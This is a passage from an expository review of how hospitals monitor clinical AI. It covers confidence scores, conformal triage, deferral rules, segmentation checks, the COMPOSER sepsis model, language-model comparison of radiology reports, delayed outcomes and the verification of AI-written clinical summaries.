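Bernhardt and colleagues mostly studied new cases from the same sources as the training data. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (2023) added corrupted images and changes of clinical site and lesion type, and no score reliably prevented confident errors. A 2026 benchmark by Steinmetz, Frouin and colleagues also tested realistic changes in the data and, according to Kalita and Singh, found no single score that was best across settings. Softmax thus remains hard to beat when a model is moved to a new setting, but it may still work poorly there.

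Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital*, trained two networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them on X-rays from other NIH patients, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions about whether an X-ray showed a particular finding. Between 47% and 66% of positive outputs were wrong, depending on the network and site.

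Confidence, measured as the distance from the cut-off between positive and negative, detected these wrong positives with an AUC of 0.61 to 0.69. It worked about as well in Hanoi as at the NIH. In Hanoi, 56.6% of one network's 1,160 positive outputs were wrong. Keeping only the more confident half reduced this share to 42.1%. A radiologist would notice the improvement but still could not rely on the remaining outputs.

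Chapagai and colleagues also tested heatmaps, which color the parts of an image that most influenced the output. They measured how much of the color fell on the chest. Adding this measure to the model's confidence never improved the AUC by more than about 0.01, and for one network in Hanoi it made error detection worse. False positives usually had heatmaps as plausible as those of true positives, so a heatmap that highlights the right area is little reason to trust a finding.

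The cut-offs between positive and negative transferred much less well than the ranking. At the NIH, one network detected edema, or fluid in the lungs, in 42% of the X-rays that showed it. With the same cut-off, it detected edema in one of 121 such X-rays at Stanford. There, it still tended to give X-rays with edema higher probabilities than those without, but nearly all the probabilities were below the cut-off.

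A cut-off for withholding doubtful outputs can fail in the same way. *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026) describes a model that classifies retinal photographs. The study set a softmax cut-off so that 95% of the outputs kept would be correct, then applied it unchanged to two outside collections.

| | Images kept | Accuracy among those kept | Wrong outputs kept per 1,000 images |
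|---|---|---|---|
| Same source | 88% | 94.7% | 47 |
| First outside collection (JSIEC) | 67% | 85.0% | 101 |
| Second outside collection (RFMiD) | 59% | 66.5% | 198 |

The monitor responded to the change by withholding more images, 41% of the second collection. But a clinic that assumed the rest met the 95% target would have accepted wrong outputs for a third of those remaining images.

Recalibrating the model before moving it to another hospital system does not solve this. Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models*, trained two networks on Stanford X-rays and adjusted their probabilities with temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a constant. They then applied the networks to another hospital system's X-rays. The scaling did not improve overall calibration there, and it raised average confidence in wrong outputs for both networks and both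 conditions, for example from 72% to 76%. The lack of overall improvement is the more important result, because the rise in confidence was inevitable. All the constants were below one, which pushes every probability away from 50%.

Calibration and error detection are also different goals. In a simulation by Bernhardt and colleagues, two models made the same predictions and ranked them in the same order of confidence, but one assigned at least 90% confidence to every prediction. That model was far worse calibrated, but both had an error-detection AUC of 0.82. Temperature scaling does not change the order either. It can bring the displayed confidence closer to the model's actual accuracy, but a monitor that withholds the least confident 10% of outputs would withhold the same ones as before.

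A hospital that wants to use a vendor's confidence score should therefore use its own labelled cases to choose the cut-off. Chapagai and colleagues likewise recommend using local labels for cut-offs and confidence scores before using them for any check based on heatmaps.

### Conformal triage

Conformal triage uses a model's doubt to decide who reviews a case. *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging* (2021) drew on interviews with four clinicians to develop two possible uses of conformal prediction. These were ruling out bleeding on a head CT before a stroke patient receives a clot-dissolving drug, and identifying emergency patients with critical conditions. Angelopoulos, Pomerantz and colleagues proposed conformal triage in 2024 and applied it to head CT.

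A simple version uses a conformal prediction set. If the set contains only "no bleed", the system releases the case without immediate review. If it contains only "bleed", the system sends the case for urgent review. For any other set, the system sends the case to a clinician for ordinary review.

*A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined which patients such a rule would release. The models predicted whether people with lung cancer would die within two years. The audit used 123 patients, 28 of whom (23%) died, from a different cohort than the training data. The team randomly split these patients 200 times into groups for adjusting the scores, setting the cut-off and testing the rule.

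The rule sent every patient to review when it used the original scores of a model based on clinical data. After Li and colleagues adjusted the scores to match the new cohort's death rate, the rule sent 42.5% of patients to review, but it released 39% of those who died. About 15% of released patients died, not much lower than the 23% in the whole cohort. The prediction sets still included the correct answer about 91% of the time, against a target of 90%.

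The conformal guarantee limits the average error rate across all patients, so the rate can be higher among those who have the condition. If the permitted error rate is α and the prevalence is π, the sets might include the condition for as few as 1 − α/π of the patients who have it. With α at 10% and π at 22.8%, that minimum is 56%.

Calibrating separately for patients who died and those who survived cut the share of deaths released without review to 1.7%, but 95.6% of patients then needed review. At a 10% error rate, the method needs at least nine deaths to set a cut-off. With fewer, it sends every patient to review, and the calibration groups contained seven deaths on average. For bleeds on head CT, a 5% error rate would require at least 19 calibration cases with a bleed, which at 5% prevalence would mean labelling about 380 scans.

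Li and colleagues built their own version of the rule, so their result does not test the 2024 design. Their cohort was also small, and the results varied a lot between random splits. Any hospital considering conformal triage should still ask what share of sick patients it would release, because neither the coverage nor the saving in workload measures this.

### Learning when to defer

Confidence rules usually assume that a clinician will do better than the model on cases where the model's confidence is low. Learned deferral tests this assumption on past cases. CoDoC, which Dvijotham and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns when to use the model's answer and when to use the clinician's. It learns this from the model's confidence scores, clinicians' past opinions and the ground truth, and needs no access to the model beyond its scores.

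Suppose a hospital has 1,000 such cases and divides them by the probability of disease that the model gave.

| Model's probability | Cases | Model right | Clinician right | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | 600 | 588 | 576 | Use the model |
| 20–70% | 250 | 175 | 215 | Defer to the clinician |
| Above 70% | 150 | 138 | 132 | Use the model |

The model alone is right on 901 cases and the clinician alone on 923. The combination is right on 941, and the clinician reads only a quarter of the cases. The advantage would probably be smaller on new patients, because the hospital chose the rule using these same cases. The hospital would also need to revise the rule if clinicians' accuracy changed.

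*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* applies a related idea to liver fibrosis, or scarring. The model was better at diagnosing early fibrosis, and radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, the most advanced stage. The combined system reduced the number of cases that needed a radiologist's assessment by between 73.7% and 92.0%. Its score for ranking patients by stage, where 1 is perfect, was 0.92 on the hospital's own test data and 0.86 to 0.87 on data from elsewhere. *ConfTriage* (2026) extends deferral to language models that assess lung nodules. It notes that earlier evaluations of such models reported accuracy but gave no calibrated rule for handing over cases.

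### Checking organ outlines

An outline can be partly right, so a monitor for segmentation usually predicts a score instead of a yes or no. The most common score is Dice, the overlap measure that Gupta and Singla used for polyps. Calculating Dice directly requires a human outline, which a new scan doesn't have.

Reverse classification accuracy avoids this problem by treating the new outline as if it were correct. A program uses it to outline reference images that people have already outlined. If the program's outlines match the human ones on at least some of those images, the new outline is probably good. Chapagai and colleagues used predicted scores of this kind to screen lung and heart outlines on 21,834 X-rays, and discarded the about 270 that scored below 0.7 or had no usable score.

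Agreement among networks can serve the same purpose. *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation* (Bennett, Woodland and colleagues, 2026) tested six methods on a model already in use at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas. The model combines five networks, so their separate outlines were available with almost no extra work. The vendor of a black-box product would have to release these outlines.

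Bennett and colleagues proposed comparing every pair of outlines by the share of their surfaces that lies within 2 mm of each other. This gives more weight to errors at the edge, which may have little effect on the Dice score of a large organ. The tests used one scan from each of 400 patients at MD Anderson and 100 from elsewhere. Three readers judged the outlines, and an outline counted as a failure if at least two of them thought it needed major editing. The counts below are calculated from the reported rates.

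| Method | Failures caught, internal (of 13) | False alarms, internal (of 387) | Failures caught, external (of 5) | False alarms, external (of 95) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 7 | 77 | 2 | 46 |
| Spread of the networks' probabilities | 10 | 143 | 5 | 44 |
| Pairwise Dice overlap | 11 | 89 | 5 | 23 |
| Pairwise surface agreement | 13 | 46 | 5 | 22 |

Surface agreement caught all 18 failures. The study reports a confidence interval of 100% to 100% for this sensitivity, but only because resampling a perfect result always gives a perfect result. With 18 failures, the true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as about 81%. Nearly four in five of the method's internal flags were false alarms, though checking 59 outlines is still far less work than checking 400.

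Softmax probably did worse here than in classification because a scan contains millions of small volume elements, most of them easy to label. A missed part of the liver may lower confidence locally without changing the scan's average much. Work on brain tumors also suggests that ensembles do better when the data change. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026) reports that using three networks instead of one helped little on familiar data, but that their disagreement rose after the data changed, while the single network's confidence did not.

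The liver monitor would be harder to set up than to run. Bennett and colleagues chose its cut-off using outlines from another 400 patients, 52 of which one radiologist judged to be failures. They point out that a hospital would also have to find failures by hand, and might have to repeat this after each update to the model.

### What the withheld cases would need

The scans in these tests had fewer problems than those a hospital's monitor would receive. Bennett and colleagues kept 1,890 of 17,911 scans for their internal cases, removing those that were not of diagnostic quality, showed only part of the liver or did not meet other criteria. In daily use, a routing mistake could send such scans to the model. Li and colleagues kept 123 of 211 patients, leaving out those whose records ended within two years without a recorded death and those missing other data. The NIH labels came from radiology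 reports, so some of the "errors" that a confidence score failed to detect were probably correct outputs compared with wrong labels.

Nobody acted on the flags in these tests, either. A risk–coverage curve leaves withheld cases out of the error count, but in a hospital someone has to read them. In the brain MRI study, the model would be right on about 32 of the 50 scans withheld from every 1,000. If a radiologist read those 50 instead and got 45 right, total errors would fall from 37 to 24, but if the radiologist got only 30 right, they would rise to 39. Radiologists' usual accuracy is a poor guide to how they would do on the withheld scans, because people often struggle with the same scans as models.

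Learned deferral has a similar problem, even though it uses clinicians' actual decisions. The clinicians made those decisions while reading the full mix of easy and difficult cases. Under a deferral rule, they would read mostly difficult cases and know that the model had been unsure about each one, which could make them more careful or just slower.

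## Observations of automated checks on AI in routine care

Hospitals have used two kinds of automated check on AI results for current patients. A sepsis model at UC San Diego withholds its risk score when a patient is unlike those in its training data. Elsewhere, language models read radiologists' finished reports, and a program compares the findings with the AI results. Fewer septic patients than expected died after the San Diego alerts began, but no study has measured how much the check contributed. Comparing reports with AI results is quick and has revealed bleeds and blood clots that radiologists missed. Its main weakness is that the radiologists had usually seen the AI result before they wrote the report.

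### A sepsis model that can decline to answer

Sepsis is organ damage caused by an extreme reaction to infection, and it accounts for about one in three hospital deaths. Early treatment saves lives, so many hospitals use software that repeatedly scores each patient's risk. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a neural network designed to predict sepsis 4 to 48 hours before clinicians suspect it.

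COMPOSER first compresses a patient's vital signs, laboratory results and the timing of the measurements into a list of numbers. A conformal test then compares this list with two stored collections, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without. If the list fits either collection, the last part of the model calculates a risk score; otherwise, COMPOSER returns "indeterminate".

Suppose each collection holds 1,000 examples and the cut-off is 5%. A patient who is more unusual than 980 of the septic examples and 990 of the non-septic examples fits neither collection and gets no score. A patient who is more unusual than only 700 of the non-septic examples fits that collection and gets a score. The test uses only the input, so it can detect that a case is unfamiliar but not that its score would have been wrong.

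The validation used records of 515,720 patients from the intensive care units and emergency departments of two US academic medical centers. COMPOSER made more than 6 million predictions, each for a short window of a patient's stay. It withheld its prediction for roughly 20% of the windows from patients without sepsis and 8% of those from patients with it. The team intended this difference and selected the two collections separately, for example by allowing different amounts of missing data, so that it could control each rate independently.

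Few septic patients went without a score altogether, because COMPOSER tries to score each patient again as new data arrive. In the median cohort, it withheld its score in every septic window for only 1.1% of septic patients. It raised no alert for 4% to 10% of septic patients, so most of these misses probably came from low risk scores rather than from the check.

The check was mainly meant to reduce false alerts, meaning alerts for patients who did not develop sepsis in the following 48 hours. At the second medical center, COMPOSER produced 85.5% fewer false alerts in intensive care than a simpler neural network that used the same data. In a 20-bed unit, that would mean fewer than one false alert an hour instead of about six. But COMPOSER also processed missing data differently from the simpler network, so the check may not account for the whole reduction.

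The share of alerts that were correct also barely changed, rising from 23.0% to 24.3%. If both models had raised the same number of correct alerts, the large fall in false alerts would have raised this share to about 67%, so the two measures probably count alerts differently. The share of correct alerts would matter more to a nurse deciding whether to believe an alert.

Shashikumar and colleagues also compared COMPOSER with the sepsis alert sold by Epic, a maker of electronic health records. COMPOSER produced 78% fewer false alerts in intensive care. In the emergency department, where UC San Diego later introduced it, the two had nearly equal rates, at 0.047 and 0.050 false alerts per patient-hour, but COMPOSER's alerts came earlier, a median of 2.1 hours before the first antibiotics order, compared with 0.6 hours for Epic's.

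It is also unclear what a clinician should do with an indeterminate result. When no alert appears, a nurse can't tell whether the patient's risk is low or the result was indeterminate. Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest sorting indeterminate cases by cause. If important laboratory results were missing, for example, the software could recommend ordering those tests. They also suggest that a hospital track the weekly or monthly rate of indeterminate results and review the model if that rate rises.

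### Deaths before and after the alerts

UC San Diego introduced COMPOSER alerts in its two emergency departments in December 2022. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) compared 5,065 septic patients from the 705 days before the alerts began with 1,152 from the 145 days after. The alerts went to nurses, who each received fewer than two a month and chose the response "Will Notify MD Immediately" in over half of cases.

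The team used a statistical model to estimate what would have happened without the alerts. The model projected the earlier trend forward and adjusted for factors such as the season and how ill the patients were.

| | Before the alerts | Expected without alerts | Observed with alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septic patients who died in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| Patients who received all the recommended early sepsis care | 48.3% | 48.4% | 53.4% |
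| Patients transferred to intensive care | 32.6% | 32.5% | 31.8% |

The first two differences from the expected values were statistically significant. The lower mortality corresponds to about 22 additional survivors. But mortality fell only 0.8 percentage points from the earlier rate. The rest of the reported 1.9-point reduction depends on the projection that mortality would otherwise have risen. The 95% range for that projection was 9.8% to 13.0%, and the observed rate was just below it.

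The number of septic patients also rose, from about 7.2 a day before the alerts to 7.9 a day after, so the number who died stayed at roughly three every four days. If the alerts led doctors to diagnose more mild cases, mortality among septic patients would fall even if the alerts saved no lives. The patients' severity scores were the same in both periods, which counts against this explanation. The second period also fell mostly in winter, when infections are more common, which could account for the extra cases. A comparison group from the same months would have helped settle the question, but both departments were using the alerts.

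Mortality fell significantly at the hospital that serves many patients with limited access to care, but not at the other, a specialist referral center. The alerts may help more where sepsis is easier to overlook, but with only two hospitals this is a guess.

Even if the alerts saved lives, the study would support the whole program and not the check in particular. The program included the risk model, the alert on the nurse's screen, the nurse's call to a doctor and months of preparation. A model that never returned "indeterminate" might have done as well. Isolating the check's effect would require comparing the same alerts with and without it, ideally at random. An easier first step would be to calculate the withheld scores in the background and count how many would have triggered a false alert and how many would have caught a case of sepsis.

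Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that their study was not randomized and that they did not look for harm, such as unnecessary antibiotics, to patients who turned out not to have sepsis. These problems are common in research on sepsis alerts. *Deployment of machine learning algorithms to predict sepsis*, a systematic review, found that other changes, such as staff training, could have affected the results of many deployments. Most post-launch studies did not report how accurate the algorithm was in use. Of the three that did, one reported an improvement and two marked declines. No randomized trial of COMPOSER appears to have been published.

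### Reading the notes when the score is uncertain

The San Diego group later added clinical notes to COMPOSER as a second source of evidence. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes COMPOSER-LLM, in which a language model reads the patient's notes when the risk score is between 0.5 and 0.75. Higher scores trigger an alert without this step, and lower scores never trigger one.

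When a score falls in the uncertain range, the language model searches the notes for signs and symptoms. A separate calculator uses these to rank sepsis against conditions that resemble it. The nurse gets an alert only if severe sepsis is among the five most likely diagnoses and the notes suggest a bacterial infection. The hospital runs the language model in its own secure cloud account. Using the model only for uncertain scores limits the cost.

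| | COMPOSER alone | With the notes |
|---|---|---|
| Stored records, 1,746 visits: sensitivity | 72.9% | 72.1% |
| Stored records: positive predictive value | 22.6% | 52.9% |
| Live use, 754 visits: sensitivity | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| Live use: positive predictive value | 25.1% | 58.2% |

If these percentages count patients, both versions detected about 98 of the 139 septic patients in live use, while false alerts fell from about 290 to about 70. The notes contain information that COMPOSER had not used, such as a doctor's description of the symptoms, which may be why the gain is so much larger than those from second models that examine the same scan as the first. The language model was much less useful without the risk score, with a sensitivity of 34.4% on the stored records when it judged sepsis from the notes alone.

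Two clinicians from the study team reviewed 50 of the false alerts and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection at the time. Many of these alerts could therefore have been useful, although an independent reviewer might have found fewer suspected infections. The live test lasted six weeks and measured accuracy, so it is unknown whether patients benefited from the change.

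### Comparing AI results with radiologists' reports

Checks that compare AI results with finished reports have covered many more patients. Flanders and colleagues asked language models to answer "true" or "false" to whether each report described a bleed inside the skull and, if true, to give the type of bleed. A person can then review the cases where the answer and the AI result differ. Radiology Business' *How Radiology Partners is using large language models to monitor AI deployment* describes using the same method to test a product before deployment. Some hospitals run the language model on their own computers to keep reports private. Dapamede, Li and colleagues (2024) did this in *Beyond FDA Clearance* for 8,966 scans for lung clots and 14,637 head CTs.

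In the largest study, by Rohren and colleagues, ChatGPT-4 Turbo read reports on 332,809 head CTs from 37 practices. Aidoc's bleed detector had marked 13,569 of the scans as positive. Radiologists reviewed the images and reports for 200 cases, all from these positives according to Flanders and colleagues. The language model had read 199 of the 200 reports correctly. Its one error was on a report of an old, shrinking collection of fluid that was partly blood.

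Carey, in *Investigators test ChatGPT-4 Turbo for radiology AI monitoring*, gives a breakdown of the disagreements. Her percentages give whole numbers of scans only if they are shares of all 200 cases:

| Detector-positive scans | Number |
|---|---|
| Language model found a bleed in the report | 120 |
| Radiologist missed a bleed that the detector had found | 7 |
| Language model misread the report | 1 |
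| Detector was wrong | 72 |
| Total | 200 |

The detector was right on 128 of its 200 positive outputs (64%). A fully automatic comparison would have given 60%, because it would have counted the seven bleeds that the radiologists missed as false positives.

Those seven bleeds are the best argument for the method. If the sample is representative, the detector found roughly 475 bleeds that the reports missed during the six-month study, with a plausible range of about 190 to 960. To find them, radiologists would have had to look again at about 5,400 scans, or 11 for each bleed. At five minutes a scan, this would have taken about 450 hours across the 37 practices.

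The study is much less informative about bleeds that the detector missed, because the 200 cases included none of the 319,240 scans the detector had marked as negative. The language model made no mistakes on the 79 reports without a bleed, but its true error rate on such reports could be almost 4%. At that rate, it would wrongly report a bleed for about 12,000 of the detector's negative scans, and these false alarms would probably far outnumber the real misses. A hospital that wants to find missed bleeds by comparing reports should first test the language model on a large sample of ordinary negative reports.

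The vendor Aidoc summarizes a similar study of a commercial detector for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. A language model read the reports on 11,999 scans, of which 1,285 showed a clot. Its readings differed from the detector's output on 373 scans, which radiologists then reviewed. In 111 of these, the detector had flagged a clot that was not in the report. The system raised an alert for 29 of the 111 because the radiologist had not engaged with the AI result. Four of the 29 alerts, about one in seven, revealed a clot that was missing from the report.

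This study also tested whether the method could detect drift, defined as an unusually high rate of disagreement for seven days in a row. A fall of 2% to 3% in the detector's specificity doubled or tripled the number of disagreements, which the method could detect in about three weeks. Such a small fall has a visible effect because disagreements are normally rare. A 2% fall would add about 214 false positives among the 10,714 scans without a clot, nearly twice the 111 on which only the detector had reported one.

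### When the language models disagree

Flanders and colleagues obtained much weaker results when nine language models read reports from 14 hospitals. On the 1,490 reports with a clear answer, the best model overall correctly identified 85% of those that described a bleed and 72% of those that did not. The smallest model did no better than chance. The team had chosen mostly reports that conflicted with the detector's output, which are harder than average, while Rohren and colleagues took a random sample of positive scans. Neither result shows how well a language model would do on all of a hospital's reports.

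Some mistakes came from the instructions. The prompt specified "intracranial" bleeding but did not mention the scalp, and the models often counted scalp swelling and bruises as bleeds inside the skull. Because the models shared this mistake, a majority vote would not correct it. For other reports, the models had too little information because they read only the radiologist's concluding summary, which sometimes contained little more than a statement that nothing had changed since the last scan.

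The choice of language model also affected the detector's apparent accuracy. Flanders and colleagues measured accuracy with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On the same scans, the same detector scored 0.571 when compared with the answers from a vote of all nine models and 0.522 when compared with those from GPT-4o alone. A hospital that changed its language model mid-year could mistake the resulting difference in scores for a change in the detector.

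The team concludes that an ensemble is more reliable than a single model. A higher score alone does not establish this, because the detector and the ensemble could agree on wrong answers. The three ensembles the team tried had similar scores, from 0.556 to 0.571, so ensembles do seem less dependent on the quirks of any one model.

### Automated and manual review compared

Automated review saves the most time when people examine only the disagreements. At two minutes per comparison, checking all 332,809 head CTs by hand would take about 11,100 hours, more than five years of one person's working time. In the lung clot study, comparing all 11,999 results by hand would take 400 hours, while reviewing the 373 disagreements at five minutes each would take 31 hours. Carey writes that Rohren and colleagues expect the language model to cost very little compared with manual review. Most of the remaining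 cost would be for the radiologists' time.

Speed matters more for products that produce many findings. *How to monitor AI in radiology*, a post by deepc, which sells AI platforms to hospitals, describes a brain imaging product with over 100 findings per case. Extracting the comparison data for 100,000 cases took three days with a language model's help, while people working without one had not finished after 64 days. The post gives no accuracy figures for either method.

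The only randomized comparison of fast automated review with the usual manual process examined reviews of doctors' work, not an AI model's. US hospitals must report how well they follow a 63-step standard for sepsis care. At UC San Diego, staff review 20 cases a month for this purpose, and doctors hear about problems three or four months after the patient has left. Boussina, Allison and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*, had a language model review every eligible case at discharge. They randomly assigned 66 emergency doctors to receive either prompt feedback from these reviews or the usual delayed feedback.

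The doctors with prompt feedback met the standard for 82.9% of their patients, compared with 70.1% for the others. Deaths and intensive care admissions did not differ significantly between the groups, though the trial was too small to detect a modest difference. Part of the improvement may have come from better record-keeping, because a doctor can meet one of the requirements by documenting a reason for giving less fluid.

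Three experts checked every case and made the final decision, so the trial did not test a fully automatic reviewer. The experts agreed with the language model 92% of the time. Without them, about 24 of the 301 patients' cases would have had the wrong verdict. Human reviewers often disagree with one another when applying this standard, so the language model may not be much worse than a single person. The trial suggests that reviewing every case promptly can change what doctors do, but a hospital would still need people to check the results.

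People are also still the main source of information about some kinds of error. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 algorithms that it developed for its own radiology departments. Together, the algorithms run more than 10,000 times a week. Automatic alerts detect crashes and memory problems. A weekly count showed that two algorithms had stopped receiving scans, one because someone had renamed an MRI series. But when an algorithm runs normally but outlines the wrong area, the team usually depends on a user to notice and report it. Mayo's staff therefore combine several methods, like the radiologists whom Chow and colleagues interviewed.

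### When the radiologist has seen the AI result

Flanders and colleagues call it incorporation bias when an AI result influences the report later used to grade that result. Their study and the one by Rohren and colleagues both have this problem, because the radiologists in both worked with the AI's help.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers nearly 400 radiologists who read over 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI detector for pulmonary embolism. At first, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported, but by the second year they rejected 12%. A program that graded the AI against the radiologists' reports would have measured a rise in its positive predictive value from 70% to 88%, even if the AI had not changed.

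Agreement may have increased because the radiologists became less critical, because the AI taught them to recognize small clots that they used to dismiss, or because the vendor improved the software. The reports don't show which explanation is right, but a fresh reading of a few hundred of the scans by radiologists who had not seen the AI results could.

Agreement with an AI can increase without people relying on it more. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* reports that agreement between radiologists and AI on chest X-rays increased over three months at one British hospital trust and stayed stable at another. The team ran the AI on stored X-rays to simulate its use, so the increase may have had a cause other than reliance, such as a change in the mix of patients.

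The method stops working if no radiologist writes a report. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that hospitals that let AI report normal X-rays alone will lose their usual way of finding discrepancies. It suggests that radiologists report a random selection of these X-rays. This would also avoid incorporation bias if the radiologists did not know the AI result.

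### Waiting for the outcome

A hospital can't immediately check a prediction about the future against a report, so it has to wait for the outcome. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems for 18 to 24 months after a large Russian healthcare organization put them into use. The models and their thresholds stayed the same throughout.

The table compares each system's performance before deployment with its performance from the seventh month on. The AUC is the probability that a patient who has the outcome gets a higher risk score than one who does not. The calibration slope should be close to 1, and a lower value means the predicted risks are too extreme.

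| Prediction | Usual wait for the outcome | AUC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | 1–3 days | 0.82 to 0.78 | 1.01 to 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 3–14 days | 0.80 to 0.75 | 0.99 to 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in specialist clinics | 2–8 weeks | 0.84 to 0.82 | 1.02 to 0.85 |
| Adverse outcome within 30 days of a scan | 7–30 days | 0.86 to 0.79 | 1.03 to 0.89 |

The system for specialist clinics made about 1,000 predictions a week. If it developed a fault, clinicians would receive between 2,000 and 8,000 more predictions before the first affected outcomes were known, and the hospital would then need enough of these outcomes to notice a pattern. Kopanitsa calls this a governance failure because the model keeps operating while the evidence of its fault is not yet available.

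One way to shorten the wait for outcomes is to use an earlier outcome as a substitute. For a model that predicts survival at 30 days, *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests also tracking how well it predicts survival at five days. The five-day check could miss a problem that affects only later deaths.

A hospital can also watch for warning signs that don't require outcome data. In Kopanitsa's study, calibration usually worsened before the AUC did, but measuring either requires outcomes. The share of missing inputs and the delay before data reached the model were available immediately. They changed before or alongside the loss of calibration and tracked it more closely than changes in patients' characteristics did. This is an association observed in only four systems from one organization, so it may not apply elsewhere.

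Missing and outdated inputs can also mislead a clinician about an individual patient. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) examined the records of BEACON, a model in clinical use that predicts respiratory failure, among other things. BEACON's risk scores fell when the latest laboratory results were old, partly because the model had learned that doctors order tests more often for patients they are worried about. A clinician could take the falling score as a sign of recovery when no one had tested the patient recently. A check like COMPOSER's, which withholds a score if too much data is missing, could catch some of these cases in time.

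### How treatment distorts the results

Even a known outcome can be misleading, because a correct prediction looks wrong if treatment prevents the problem, as Andersen and colleagues note. Suppose a model raises alerts for 100 of 1,000 patients, and treatment prevents half of the deteriorations that would have occurred among those 100. The correct alerts for patients whose deterioration was prevented would then look like false alarms.

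| | If no one acted on the alerts | With treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with an alert who deteriorate | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 10 of 900 | 10 of 900 |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| Negative predictive value | 98.9% | 98.9% |

The model is equally good in both columns, but a hospital that saw only the second column might replace it. If treatment had prevented all 40 deteriorations, the positive predictive value would have been zero. The negative predictive value stays the same because the alerts did not affect the care of the other 900 patients.

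Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this problem. When the share of patients who received treatment rose by 16 percentage points, sensitivity appeared about 40% lower than it really was, and the positive predictive value about 65% lower. They propose a correction:

true positive predictive value = observed value − CE / P(A)

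Here P(A) is the share of patients with an alert, and CE is the change the model causes in the overall rate of the outcome. In the example, the alerts reduce deteriorations from 50 to 30 per 1,000, so CE is −0.02. P(A) is 0.1, so the formula gives 0.2 + 0.2, which is the correct 40%.

A hospital does not know how many patients would have deteriorated without the alerts, so Ansari and colleagues estimate CE from the effect of the treatment and the change in how often doctors give it. If treatment prevents 40 deteriorations for every 100 patients treated, and the alerts raise the share of patients treated from 10% to 15%, CE is −0.4 × 0.05, or −0.02. The estimate will be wrong if treated and untreated patients differ in ways that are not in the records. The method also assumes a single prediction per patient, so it would need changes to work for COMPOSER.

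A randomized trial avoids most of these assumptions. If the hospital withholds the alerts or the treatment from a random group, the outcomes in that group show how accurate the model is. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) explains that adding the treated group to the analysis brings the bias back, while leaving it out makes the results less precise. It proposes reweighting the treated patients so that they resemble the patients the hospital would have seen without treatment. Once clinicians rely on an alert, withholding it from some patients may be unethical, so the best time to collect this evidence is before or during the launch.

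The distortion may have affected some of the results from Russia. Staff acted on the scores that predicted transfers to intensive care. If they prevented some transfers, the model would have appeared to lose accuracy and overestimate risk, as it did. The distortion probably does not explain the whole decline, because the outpatient system, which raised no alerts that interrupted clinicians, also became less well calibrated.

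Sepsis alerts can also make a model look better than it is. Researchers usually identify sepsis in medical records partly by whether a doctor ordered blood cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt both. In the BEACON records, doctors ordered tests within four hours of 74% of alarms, compared with 60% of randomly chosen periods. Some of that difference must reflect how ill the patients already were. A hospital could check for this effect by having clinicians review a sample of alerts and judge, from the evidence available before each one, whether the patient had sepsis.

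## Checking AI-written clinical text one document at a time

A bleed detector gives a single answer, but an AI-written discharge summary contains dozens of claims and can also leave out something the next doctor needs to know. Checkers either compare each claim with the patient's record or score the whole document against a list of criteria. The best ones have agreed with clinicians about as often as clinicians agree with one another, but mostly on text that was correct. Where serious errors are rare, most of a checker's flags are likely to be false alarms.

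### Wrong claims and missing ones

Small error rates add up over a document. If each claim has a 99% chance of being right and the errors are independent, a summary with 30 claims has only a 74% chance of containing no error.

Invented claims, usually called hallucinations, get the most attention, but omissions seem to be more common. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study in which clinicians evaluated AI-written notes by examining 12,999 sentences, and found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. They judged that 44% of the hallucinations could affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* lists a 2026 study of 100 AI-written summaries, in which physicians found two with hallucinations and 25 with omissions.

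A checker can find false claims by comparing each claim in the document with the patient's record. To find omissions, it has to identify which facts in the record belong in the document, then look for each one. Choosing those facts takes clinical judgment, because a summary should leave out most of a long record, and a surgeon and a family doctor need different parts of it.

### Comparing each claim with the record

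Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, describe a system from Stanford that checks a document in four steps:

1. A language model splits the document into short claims that each make one point.
2. The model splits the notes in the patient's record into facts in the same way, and the system stores them in a searchable database.
3. For each claim, a search program retrieves the most relevant facts, up to 50 in the best version.
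4. The language model compares the claim with these facts, labels it "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed", and gives a reason.

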